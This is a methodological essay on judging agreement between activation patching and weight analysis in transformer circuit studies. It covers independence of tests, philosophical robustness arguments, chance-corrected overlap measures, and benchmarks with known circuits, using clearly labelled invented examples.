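Among true claims, those that pass test A are no more likely than the rest to pass test B, and the same holds among false claims. Considering the two groups separately is important, since two good tests will often agree across all claims simply because both tend to be right.

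Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.30, and test A passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so they go from 3:7 to 12:7 and the probability rises to 0.63. What a second pass adds depends on how test B treats the claims that have already passed A:

$$\frac{P(H \mid A^+, B^+)}{P(\neg H \mid A^+, B^+)} = \frac{12}{7} \times \frac{P(B^+ \mid A^+, H)}{P(B^+ \mid A^+, \neg H)}$$

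If B is equally accurate and its errors are independent, the last ratio is again 4 and the probability rises to 0.87. If B instead passes 90% of the true claims that passed A and 80% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the probability rises only to 0.66.

| Result of test B, after a pass on A | Independent errors | B mostly repeats A |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Fail | 0.30 | 0.46 |

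A failure on the independent test returns the probability to its value before the first result, so a method that can add a lot of support can also remove a lot.

Testing each version of B on its own would not distinguish them, because the one that mostly repeats A may also pass 80% of all true claims and 20% of all false ones. To do so, it would have to pass 40% of the true claims that A rejects and 5% of the false claims that A rejects. So showing that a weight measure is accurate is not enough to show that it adds anything to patching.

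Two methods can pass the same true claims without weakening the evidence from their agreement. If B passed 90% of the true claims that passed A but only 20% of the false ones, the probability that a claim passing both is true would reach 0.89. Shared false positives do weaken that evidence, so an audit of two methods should concentrate on how both could support a false claim.

### Two measurements of one model

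Patching and weight analysis can be independent evidence even though activations depend only on the weights and the text. Both methods are used to study the same weights, but they are independent if they don't share errors. Similarly, two thermometers in the same bath both respond to the water's temperature, and their agreement is informative unless the same fault affects both.

Sometimes a property of the weights makes one method misleading but not the other. In the MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied, the output matrix made a patch look meaningful, but analyzing that matrix directly showed that the patch was misleading.

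In other cases both methods miss the same effect. Path patching holds other heads fixed, and an OV table describes one head at a time, so neither shows how other heads respond when one is removed. In the IOI circuit, neither would have revealed the backup heads that take over from the name movers. Agreement between the methods therefore corroborates the claim that the name movers normally copy the right name, but not the claim that the model cannot do without them.

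Whether two methods are independent therefore depends on the claim being tested as well as the methods. "This head copies names to the output on IOI sentences" combines two claims, that the head can copy names and that the model relies on it to do so. An OV table tests only the first, so if the head can copy names but the model doesn't rely on it to do so, the table will usually still show copying.

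The size of this effect depends on why patching produces false positives. The earlier claim had a probability of 0.63 after a positive patching result. Suppose half of patching's false positives are heads that cannot copy names, and the other half are heads that can copy names but that the model does not rely on. Suppose also that the weight check passes 80% of true claims, 20% of false claims about heads that cannot copy, and 80% of false claims about heads that can. It then passes half of the false claims overall, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and raises the probability to 0.73. The weight check still helps, but much less than a fully independent test would.

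### Assumptions that patching and weight analysis share

The table lists the main ways either method can mislead in a typical study, where a researcher uses patching to select heads and then reads their OV matrices.

| Source of error | Patching | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a whole head as the unit | Yes | Yes |
| Linear approximation | Only in attribution patching and direct effects on the logits | Yes |
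| Heads missed in the search | Yes | Yes, if patching chose the heads |
| One researcher's label for the role | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of texts | Yes | No, unless data weight the matrices |
| Replacement activations and compensating heads | Yes | No |
| Embedding as a stand-in for a head's real input | No | Yes |
| Connections the model does not use | No | Yes |

The last four rows are the case for combining the methods, because each of these errors normally affects only one of them.

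The first row is harder to deal with. If a function belongs to several heads together, both methods still return a separate result for each head. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and they give an example from neuroscience. Researchers could decode task variables from a population of prefrontal neurons even after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own. A study that looked only at selective neurons would have missed this. For circuits, researchers could test the unit by comparing whole heads with the singular components or multi-head subcomponents of the same weights, but not by measuring whole heads a second time.

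Attribution patching and OV tables both rely on linear approximations, so a weight check using OV tables is more independent of activation patching than of attribution patching, even though both are patching methods. Weight-analysis methods that use ablation to choose among directions in the weights, such as parameter decomposition, also share errors with patching.

Selecting heads by patching leaves some heads unchecked and also changes which false-positive rate matters. Wang and colleagues compared the name movers' copy scores with the average for ordinary heads, but the relevant comparison is with heads that patching would pick out by mistake. Patching on IOI sentences favours heads that affect the logits of names. Even when the claimed role of such heads is wrong, their OV matrices may copy names more often than those of other heads.

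Choosing the highest-scoring heads from many candidates also exaggerates their effects. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that automated methods often scan many possible circuits and refine their hypotheses as they go, which can make an estimate from a fixed sample misleading. Some heads will rank high because of the particular sentences in the sample. A weight score doesn't depend on those sentences, provided the researcher fixed the scoring rule beforehand.

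The label is the easiest assumption for researchers to remove. Someone who already calls a head a name mover will test whether it copies names, as Wang and colleagues did, and may not ask what else it copies. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, test it blind on models they have not examined, and only then intervene. This is close to Popper's idea of a severe test. Elhelo and Geva approached the same standard when they scored every head for a function before looking up the known heads.

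Work that appears independent can share an assumption with the published circuits it is checked against. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning to find circuits, then checks how many components of the published circuits they recover. The paper argues that people found those circuits without using its reward, so recovering them shows that the agents captured the real mechanism. But researchers relied on patching to find the IOI circuit, and the paper also judges its circuits by faithfulness. A high recovery rate is good evidence that the agents can reproduce human patching results, but it would not reveal an error caused by patching itself.

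### Robustness and its critics

Philosophers usually discuss agreement between methods under the name of robustness. William Wimsatt, in his 1981 essay "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination", argued that we have better reason to believe in something if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He was equally interested in illusory robustness, where the methods only seem independent. In one case, biologists had built a series of mathematical models that seemed to agree that natural selection rarely acts on groups, until Michael Wade showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that biased them towards this conclusion.

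Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* contains a likely example of replication being treated as corroboration. The page reserves the verdict "triangulated" for claims supported by methods whose failure modes do not overlap, and says that running patching twice with different settings is only replication. Yet its typical case of triangulation is the IOI heads on which Wang and colleagues, ACDC and EAP-IG all agree. All three depend on patching or an estimate of it, so by the page's own rule their agreement is replication. The page also says that a claim should lose the verdict if its methods turn out to share a hidden assumption, and the shared reliance on patching is already known.

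Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that independent tests are not always better than repeating one test. In a simple version of their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or gives positive results at random. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one is positive 20% of the time, and the claim again starts at 0.30. For two positive results from one instrument, the ratio of their probabilities under a true and a false claim is

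$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.8 \times 0.2^2} = 7.25$$

and for one positive result from each of two separate instruments it is

$$\left(\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)^2 \approx 5.06$$

The claim's probability rises to 0.76 if both positive results come from one instrument, and to 0.68 if they come from two. An instrument that gives random results would rarely give two positives in a row, so a second positive from the same instrument is also evidence that it works.

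This applies to circuit discovery when the problem is random variation, as it largely is with ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the method at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in at least two runs. But if an unreliable instrument always repeats its first result, as a patch would if it worked through a dormant pathway, a second positive result adds no support and the claim reaches only 0.49. Repeating a method is better than using a different one when the problem is noise, but worse when the problem is bias.

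Jacob Stegenga raised another difficulty in "Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance" (2009). In practice, different methods often disagree and scientists have no agreed way of combining the results, so advice to look for agreement is of little help when the evidence conflicts. In one of his examples, different kinds of study favour different routes of influenza transmission.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* reports that for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), a circuit derived from weights and another from attribution patching had almost no components in common. The page gives three possible reasons: one method may be faulty, the two may detect different real properties, or "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" may not refer to one definite thing. Each calls for a different response, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell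 which is correct. The page is right to count the disagreement as a finding, since a researcher who reported only the preferred circuit would be discarding the more informative result.

Robert Hudson went further in *Seeing Things* (2014) and denied that scientists rely on robustness much at all. He discussed mesosomes, pouches in bacterial membranes that electron microscopists reported for years but that turned out to be artifacts of sample preparation. Some philosophers credit agreement among independent techniques with exposing the mistake. Hudson argued that microbiologists instead worked out which ways of preparing samples were reliable. In his view, a method of unknown quality adds little support to a result from a well-understood one. He did value what he called targeted testing, where scientists choose another method because it can resolve a specific doubt about the first.

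The best weight checks on patching fit Hudson's description of a targeted test. Makelov and colleagues worried that a patch worked only because of a direction that the next matrix ignores, which they could check by inspecting that matrix. McDougall and colleagues used head 10.7's full OV table to check whether the label "name" came from the head or from the IOI sentences. Both checks would be worth doing even for someone who rejects the general argument from robustness. Hudson's account is less good at explaining why it matters that the weight check does not share patching's errors. A targeted test has to be free of the error it tests for, which is the independence condition applied to one error at a time.

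### Which kind of evidence a circuit claim needs

Mechanistic Validity takes the strictest view of agreement between methods, requiring a claim to have support from two families of methods because patching and weight analysis miss different things. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* adds that combining ablation with patching gives a claim less support than combining either one with weight analysis. A claim supported by both kinds of evidence can survive the discovery of a serious flaw in one of them, which no amount of patching alone can guarantee.

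Philosophers of medicine have defended a similar rule. *Mechanisms, good and bad* quotes the thesis that a causal claim needs "both evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms". A drug trial shows that patients improve, and knowledge of the mechanism helps rule out other causes of the improvement. The parallel with circuits is imperfect because patching already intervenes on the mechanism.

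Requiring evidence from two families shouldn't be a fixed rule, though, because a second test from the same family can sometimes add more. In the example above, a weight check that passes half of all false claims multiplies the odds by only 1.6. A further patching experiment, on new sentences with a different kind of replacement, would multiply them by about 2.7 if it passed 80% of the true claims that had passed the first experiment and 30% of the false ones. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a similar protocol. A circuit must pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, and both effects must hold when the same content appears in another language or style. Long calls this triangulation, although every test is an intervention and so belongs to one family. The standard is still demanding, because it would reject circuits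 that depend on one language's surface cues. Long also plans to run random "placebo" circuits through the same tests and set the pass mark by how many of them pass, which would supply the false-positive rate that most studies lack.

Others hold that only interventions can settle causal claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not answer a question on a higher one. Saying that a model relies on a head means that changing the head would change the output, and an OV table does not test this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh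 the same but behave differently near a magnet.

Hu and colleagues argue that an ablation supports a claim about its effect on the tested prompts, but is "not yet a unique localisation" of the behaviour. It also leaves the component's role open. In their example, switching off one brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its effect did not reveal what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. Weight analysis can supply such a prediction, as when Merullo and colleagues used composition scores to choose which direction of the S-inhibition heads to alter.

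One can also argue that the weights should come first. They do not depend on a set of prompts, and together with the architecture they determine everything the model computes, including the result of every possible patch.

The weights are primary in the sense that together they determine what the model computes, but nobody reads them all together. An OV table, for example, uses only a small fraction of them. Taking all of them into account for a given text requires running the model on that text, and finding the effect of a change requires running it again with the change, which is a patching experiment. The parts of the weights that people can read on their own don't settle which of the model's computations matter for a behaviour.

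### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make an objection that applies even to perfect agreement. They argue that a high score on a validation measure, such as faithfulness, shows that a mechanism is consistent with the model, but not that it is the cause of the behaviour. For that, a study needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which its evidence would single out one causal explanation. Economists routinely state theirs, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list three for activation patching:

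- The patched components account for all the causal pathways (circuit completeness).
- The patch does not open a dormant or parallel pathway (pathway exclusivity).
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question (metric sufficiency).

The calculation with two tests shows why agreement cannot replace such assumptions. It grouped all alternatives to the claim into one, under which the tests would usually fail. Suppose instead that the claim and one rival each start with a probability of 0.30 and predict the same results in both tests. After two independent passes, each has a probability of 0.48. Further tests of the same kind can never raise the claim's probability above 0.50. The coset and representation accounts of permutation multiplication were rivals of this sort for much of the early evidence.

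Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, and found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers used a validation measure in place of an identification argument, and three more did not clearly separate the two. One person coded all ten, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they do not present the counts as estimates for the field.

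Their larger audit is much weaker than it looks. Two people coded 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text, so the result was close to guaranteed. Lin and Liu still call it the robust finding. The number of papers that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

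Lin and Liu are also unfair to the IOI study. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26, and criticise them for not engaging with the parallel-pathway concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. Wang and colleagues did test completeness, and they reported sets of heads for which the circuit failed. But they did not say how the causal claim should change as a result, which Lin and Liu's proposal would require. Under that proposal, researchers would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, number the assumptions in the main text, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain what follows if one fails.

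Lin and Liu anticipate that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. Weight analysis can test pathway exclusivity, as it did for Makelov and colleagues. It can help test completeness if researchers score every head and then ablate the high-scoring heads that patching missed. It cannot test metric sufficiency, because the weights don't show whether the difference between two names' logits is the right measure of what the model does with a sentence.

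## How to measure agreement between methods

Suppose researchers search GPT-2 small for a circuit twice, once by patching and once by analyzing the weights, and get two lists of heads. Some heads will probably appear on both lists. To decide whether this overlap is evidence for the circuit, the researchers need a measure of agreement and an estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Two lists of heads

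In an invented case, patching selects 26 of the model's 144 heads, and the weights select 20. Twelve heads are on both lists.

| | Weights select | Weights reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching selects | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Patching rejects | 8 | 110 | 118 |
| Total | 20 | 124 | 144 |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{12}{34} \approx 0.35$$

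Identical lists have an overlap $J$ of 1, but lists of different lengths always have a lower one. Even if all 20 heads identified from the weights were among the 26 identified by patching, $J$ would be 20/26, or 0.77.

Two methods that picked heads at random would share 26 × 20/144, or 3.6 heads on average, and would share 12 or more about once in 200,000 attempts. But this assumes that every head is equally likely to appear on a list. Suppose both methods can pick only from the same 60 heads in the late layers, perhaps because both look for direct effects on the logits. The chance overlap is then 8.7 heads, and random lists would share 12 or more about 6% of the time, although $J$ is 0.35 in both cases.

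*Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility*, a page of the Mechanistic Validity website, recommends comparing a head's weight score with the scores of random heads from the same layer. The same idea applies to whole lists of heads. If the methods select $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ of the 12 heads in layer $\ell$, the overlap expected by chance is $\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell / 12$. For their baseline, Sheng and Fu drew groups of connections at random but favoured those with high scores. Their dense and sparse models had an overlap of 0.163 on these groups, compared with 0.155 for the baseline. They compared models, but the baseline would also suit methods.

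Cohen's kappa corrects for chance directly:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of heads that both methods classify the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the invented case the methods agree on 122 of 144 heads, or 85%, but random lists of the same lengths would agree on 73%. Kappa is therefore 0.43. With only 60 candidates, kappa falls to 0.23.

Kappa counts joint rejections as agreement, so researchers can also raise it by adding candidates that neither method would select. If they added thousands of neurons and both methods rejected them all, kappa would approach 0.52 even though the two lists of selected heads stayed the same.

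Both measures depend on the cut-offs that turn scores into lists. Spearman's rank correlation avoids cut-offs by comparing the full rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ heads,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation across all 144 heads gives the order of irrelevant heads as much weight as the order of important ones. If two methods ranked the top 26 heads identically and the other 118 in unrelated orders, the correlation would average about 0.45. It would average about 0.75 if they agreed only in ranking the 72 heads in the later layers above the 72 in the earlier layers, even though that agreement would be little help in finding a circuit.

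Researchers also have to decide whether to rank heads by signed patching effect or by its absolute size. A signed ranking would put the negative name movers last, even though they are among the heads that matter most. Ranking by absolute size would avoid this.

None of these measures shows whether one list contains the other. Elhelo and Geva used weight scores to identify the five name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 25 other heads. The Jaccard overlap with the five known heads is therefore at most 5/30, or 0.17, even though the weight-based list includes all five.

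### Two tasks and two methods

Agreement well above chance may still have little to do with the task. For example, both methods might favour heads with large outputs whatever behaviour the researcher is studying. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed a similar problem with personality tests in "Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959). They measured several traits, using every method for every trait, and compared all the correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) calls this a fully crossed design and adapts the approach to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

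For circuits, tasks take the place of traits. Suppose researchers score every head by patching and by weights, for both IOI and greater-than, and obtain these invented rank correlations:

| | Patching, IOI | Weights, IOI | Patching, greater-than | Weights, greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, IOI | (0.60) | | | |
| Weights, IOI | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Patching, greater-than | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.60) | |
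| Weights, greater-than | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.45 for IOI and 0.40 for greater-than, which measures convergent validity. For discriminant validity, these correlations should exceed those between different methods on different tasks, and they do (0.20 and 0.15). They should also exceed the correlation between the two tasks within each method. This holds for patching (0.30) but not for weight analysis. The weight scores for IOI correlate more strongly with the weight scores for greater-than (0.50) than with the patching results for IOI (0.45), so much of what they measure may have nothing to do with either task. Campbell and Fiske also looked for the same pattern of relations between traits under every method, which here would require at least three tasks.

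Many weight measures would fail this test because they don't depend on the task. For example, the eigenvalue copying score of an OV matrix is the same for every task. The two weight columns would then be identical, so patching on IOI would agree equally well with the weights "for IOI" and the weights "for greater-than". To pass, a weight score must include information specific to the task, such as a list of names for IOI and a list of years for greater-than.

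### Unreliable scores

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which indicate how consistent a method's results are. For patching, a researcher could estimate reliability by correlating head scores from two separate samples of sentences. An OV matrix is the same every time, but a score computed from it can depend on which names the researcher tested. Comparing scores from two separate lists of names would show this.

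Low reliability limits how strongly two methods can correlate. Classical test theory treats a score $X$ as a true score plus random error, $X = T_X + E_X$, and defines reliability as the share of the variance that comes from the true score:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors of the two methods are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between $X$ and $Y$, but they do increase both variances. The observed correlation is therefore

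$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 the observed correlation can be at most $\sqrt{0.48}$, or 0.69.

Correcting for unreliability raises the two methods' correlation on IOI from 0.45 to about 0.65. The correlation between the weight scores for the two tasks rises less, from 0.50 to about 0.63, because weight scores are more reliable than patching scores. Agreement on IOI now narrowly passes, but agreement on greater-than still fails, with a corrected correlation of 0.58.

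Patching on more sentences raises the ceiling on the correlation between the methods. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of sentences would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75, and the ceiling to 0.77. In a large enough sample, an observed correlation above the ceiling would suggest that the methods share errors and so are not independent.

Overlap between lists has a similar limit, because repeated runs of ACDC select different edges, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Suppose any two runs share 40% of their combined edges, and every run consists of the same core plus edges that appear in no other run. The core would make up about 57% of each run, so a second method that found exactly the core would have an overlap of only about 57% with any single run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying the discovery settings produced many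 different circuits in GPT-2 small, and recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

### Pass marks for overlap

Mechanistic Validity sets a pass mark of 0.5 for the Jaccard overlap between methods from different families, in circuits of up to 20 components. Other pages of the site use different cut-offs. *B09 — Weight Classifier* treats an overlap above 0.7 as strong agreement and one below 0.3 as a sign that the methods capture different structure. *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* rates an overlap of 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.1 to 0.4 as weak, and labels the circuit claim "Underdetermined" below 0.1. *F03 — Convergent Validity* adds cut-offs for kappa (substantial above 0.6, poor below 0.4) and Spearman's correlation (strong above 0.8, weak below 0.5).

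By these rules, the invented overlap of 0.35 counts as weak and is below the 0.5 pass mark, while the kappa of 0.43 falls between the two labels. These labels would be the same whether the methods chose from 144 heads or only from the same 60, unless the researcher recomputed kappa.

None of the Jaccard cut-offs corrects for chance overlap. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model, random selection produced overlaps of 0.75 to 0.77, which would count as strong agreement. The cut-offs also ignore differences in list length. If weight analysis selected 12 heads, all from a 26-head circuit, the overlap would be 12/26, or 0.46, and the comparison would fail even though every selected head was correct. Under the rank-correlation cut-offs, perfect agreement on the top 26 heads and none elsewhere would count as weak, while merely preferring later layers would count as moderate.

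The rules for making the lists also cause problems. *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* selects the top fifth of heads by attribution score, which is 29 heads in GPT-2 small even if only five matter. It selects heads from the weight classifier by F1 score, but F1 measures how well a classifier performs across many heads, so a single head doesn't have an F1 score.

### Two overlap figures without data

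Two results on the site appear to conflict. *Case Study* estimates an overlap of 0.61 between patching and weight analysis for IOI, while the other result is a Jaccard overlap of about zero between a circuit from a weight classifier and one from attribution patching. *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* and the page on convergent validity report the near-zero overlap for subject-verb agreement, but *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* applies it to IOI as well.

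Both claims might be true, since the comparisons may have used different weight measures and different kinds of patching, but the site supplies no data for either. Its minimum reporting rule requires both lists of components, and the report template in *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* leaves the lists, their lengths and the exact overlap blank. *B09 — Weight Classifier* names a script for the comparison but gives no output from it. *Design Principles* repeats the near-zero result as "observed in this project", again without data.

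An overlap of "about zero" is hard to interpret because the lengths of the lists are missing. Two random lists of five heads from GPT-2 small would share no heads 84% of the time, so zero overlap would be unsurprising. Random lists of 26 and 20 heads would share none only about 1% of the time, so zero overlap would suggest that the methods systematically choose different heads.

According to *B09 — Weight Classifier*, researchers train the classifier on circuits from attribution patching, ACDC or manual work, using features of each head such as the norm of its OV matrix and the ratio of its two largest singular values. A high overlap with attribution patching could therefore mean that the classifier had learned to imitate patching, which would not be corroboration. If the overlap is near zero, the classifier could simply have failed to learn its labels. The expectation in *Criterion C2 —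 Structural Plausibility* that a copying head has an OV matrix close to rank one is also doubtful, because such a matrix writes along a single direction and could not copy thousands of different names.

The figure of 0.61 has even less support. It is the only comparison with a value in *Case Study*'s multitrait-multimethod matrix for IOI and greater-than; the others are question marks. If the comparison used the full 26-head circuit, an overlap of 0.61 would require a weight-based list with at least 16 of those heads, but Wang and colleagues examined the weights of only five. *Case Study* also gives 87% as the drop in logit difference from ablating the circuit, but 87% is the share that remains when only the circuit is left intact. *Case Study* itself notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison, so neither 0.61 nor zero is an established result.

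### What a disagreement can mean

The site's advice on disagreement is still useful without its numbers. *Design Principles* repeats the three explanations from the page on convergent validity: a method is flawed, the methods measure two different real properties, or the circuit is badly defined. *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* splits the first explanation into two, one where the weights are at fault and one where attribution patching is, and omits the third.

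*G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* suggests using exact patching on the components that only weight analysis selected, to check whether attribution patching caused the disagreement. This is a sensible first step because attribution patching gives only an estimate, and exact patching can show where that estimate is wrong. If patching those components has no effect, weight analysis may have selected them by mistake, or the model may use them for something else. Patching them on a different task could help distinguish these possibilities.

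The page's preferred test is distributed alignment search on both sets of components. Under this test, the weight classifier is at fault if its components score hardly better than random vectors and the attribution components score much better. But distributed alignment search also intervenes on activations, so it is not a neutral way to decide between patching and weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can even find a successful direction in an MLP with random weights. A comparison with random vectors does not fully address this problem, because those vectors are not optimised to change the output.

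If the circuit's name covers several mechanisms, the overlap between the two methods' results should rise when researchers divide the task into narrower cases. For subject-verb agreement, they could compare the methods separately on sentences with and without another noun between the subject and the verb.

Low overlap can also occur between interchangeable circuits. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues again found that ACDC selected different edges for words of different frequencies, but edges found for one frequency band worked well for the others. The edges shared by most bands recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy in all five models. So before attributing low overlap to different mechanisms, researchers should test whether each method's circuit can replace the other.

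### Models with known circuits

When two methods disagree about GPT-2 small, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. They can instead test the methods on models whose circuits they built in. *Tracr* (2023) turns human-readable programs into transformer weights, so each step of the program has a known place in the model. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 such programs with their compiled models. GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so they wrote the rest by hand.

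Compiled models are too easy a test for weight analysis. Most of their weights are exactly zero, so a composition score could rule out many connections that would only be weak in a trained model. They also have no superposition, one of the main reasons a trained model's weights are hard to interpret.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to follow known circuits. They matched each step of a program to a component of a new network, replaced the corresponding activations in both with activations from another input, and trained the network to give the same output as the program. This alone allowed components outside the circuit to affect the answer, so they also replaced activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. The benchmark contains 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the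 IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of the models. They scored each by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. ACDC beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly. In the circuit discovery tests of a later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), attribution and mask-optimisation methods did best.

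The InterpBench results do not include a method that uses only weights, and the benchmark would not be entirely fair to one. Gupta and colleagues used interventions on activations to define which components belong to the circuit. Swapping the activations of a component outside the circuit has no effect on the task's inputs, but the component's weights may still do something on other inputs. The benchmark would penalize a weight method for selecting that component, even though the finding might be correct. Setting outside components to zero changed the output of some models, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true. They also suspect that plain EAP performed worse because their training procedure left the models with very small gradients, so the benchmark partly measures how well a method handles models trained this way.

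The IOI model also cannot test whether a method picks the right head within a layer. It has six layers of four heads, and Gupta and colleagues matched each step of the algorithm to a whole layer. The models based on programs are better for comparing lists of heads because each step that uses attention belongs to a randomly chosen head in its layer.

Even with these flaws, known circuits would let researchers count how many of the components that patching wrongly selects are also selected by weight analysis, which they cannot do in GPT-2 small. This would measure how often the two methods make the same false positives, which is what the independence condition concerns. Doing this well would require compiled models to expose weight measures that fail even under ideal conditions, and trained models to estimate more realistic error rates.

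### Members, connections and roles

All the overlaps in the invented case concern which heads belong to the circuit. Two methods can agree on every head and still disagree about how the heads are connected. Twelve heads in twelve different layers have 66 possible direct connections from an earlier head to a later one, so two circuits with 20 connections each could use the same 12 heads without sharing any connection. If both sets of 20 were picked at random from the 66, they would share about six. The chance level should therefore be based on the possible connections between heads that both methods selected, because including all the connections in the model would make agreement about the heads look like agreement about the connections.

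The set of possible edges also depends on whether researchers represent the inputs to a head's queries and keys together or separately, and Sheng and Fu did both. If a patching study combines these inputs but a weight analysis computes separate composition scores for queries and keys, their lists of edges are not comparable.

Measuring agreement on roles requires a shared list of roles and rules for assigning them. For head 10.7, patching suggested "negative name mover" and the OV table suggested suppression of copied tokens in general. The methods agree that the head lowers the logit of a token it attends to, but not on how widely it does so. This would count as full agreement if the only categories were "copies" and "suppresses", but as disagreement if "names only" and "all tokens" were separate categories. Researchers can compute kappa for roles too, but its value will depend on how finely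 they divide the roles. Some methods also cannot detect certain roles. Token tables, for example, cannot identify heads that pass on a position, so the lack of a label from them should count as missing data, not disagreement.

### What to fix beforehand and report afterwards

Before comparing results, researchers should decide whether their claim is about members, connections or roles, and which components could appear on each list. They should also fix the length or cut-off of both lists, how to treat ties and negative effects, the texts for patching and the tokens for the weight score. They should choose the chance baseline in advance too, because a researcher who has already seen an overlap of 12 heads will be tempted to choose a baseline of 3.6 over one of 8.7 to make the agreement look stronger. If possible, someone who hasn't seen the patching results should compute the weight scores.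 Researchers should also plan to include at least one other task, and state beforehand which results would count as disagreement.

The study should publish every candidate's scores from both methods so that readers can try other cut-offs. For GPT-2 small, the table has only 144 rows. It should also report the Jaccard overlap with its chance level and highest possible value, as well as each method's overlap with itself on new texts or tokens. Sheng and Fu also ask for the pruning threshold and any control experiments that limit the interpretation.

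The heads on only one list deserve as much attention as the shared ones. Mechanistic Validity calls the intersection of independently found circuits the "robust core" and treats claims about it as better supported. In the invented case this core has 12 heads, but if both methods could choose only from the same 60 heads, random selections of the same sizes would share 8.7 on average. The researchers could patch the 8 heads found only by weight analysis, along with random heads from the same layers, on both the original task and a second one. They could also score the weights of the 14 heads found only by patching for functions that the original score did not cover, such as passing on a position.
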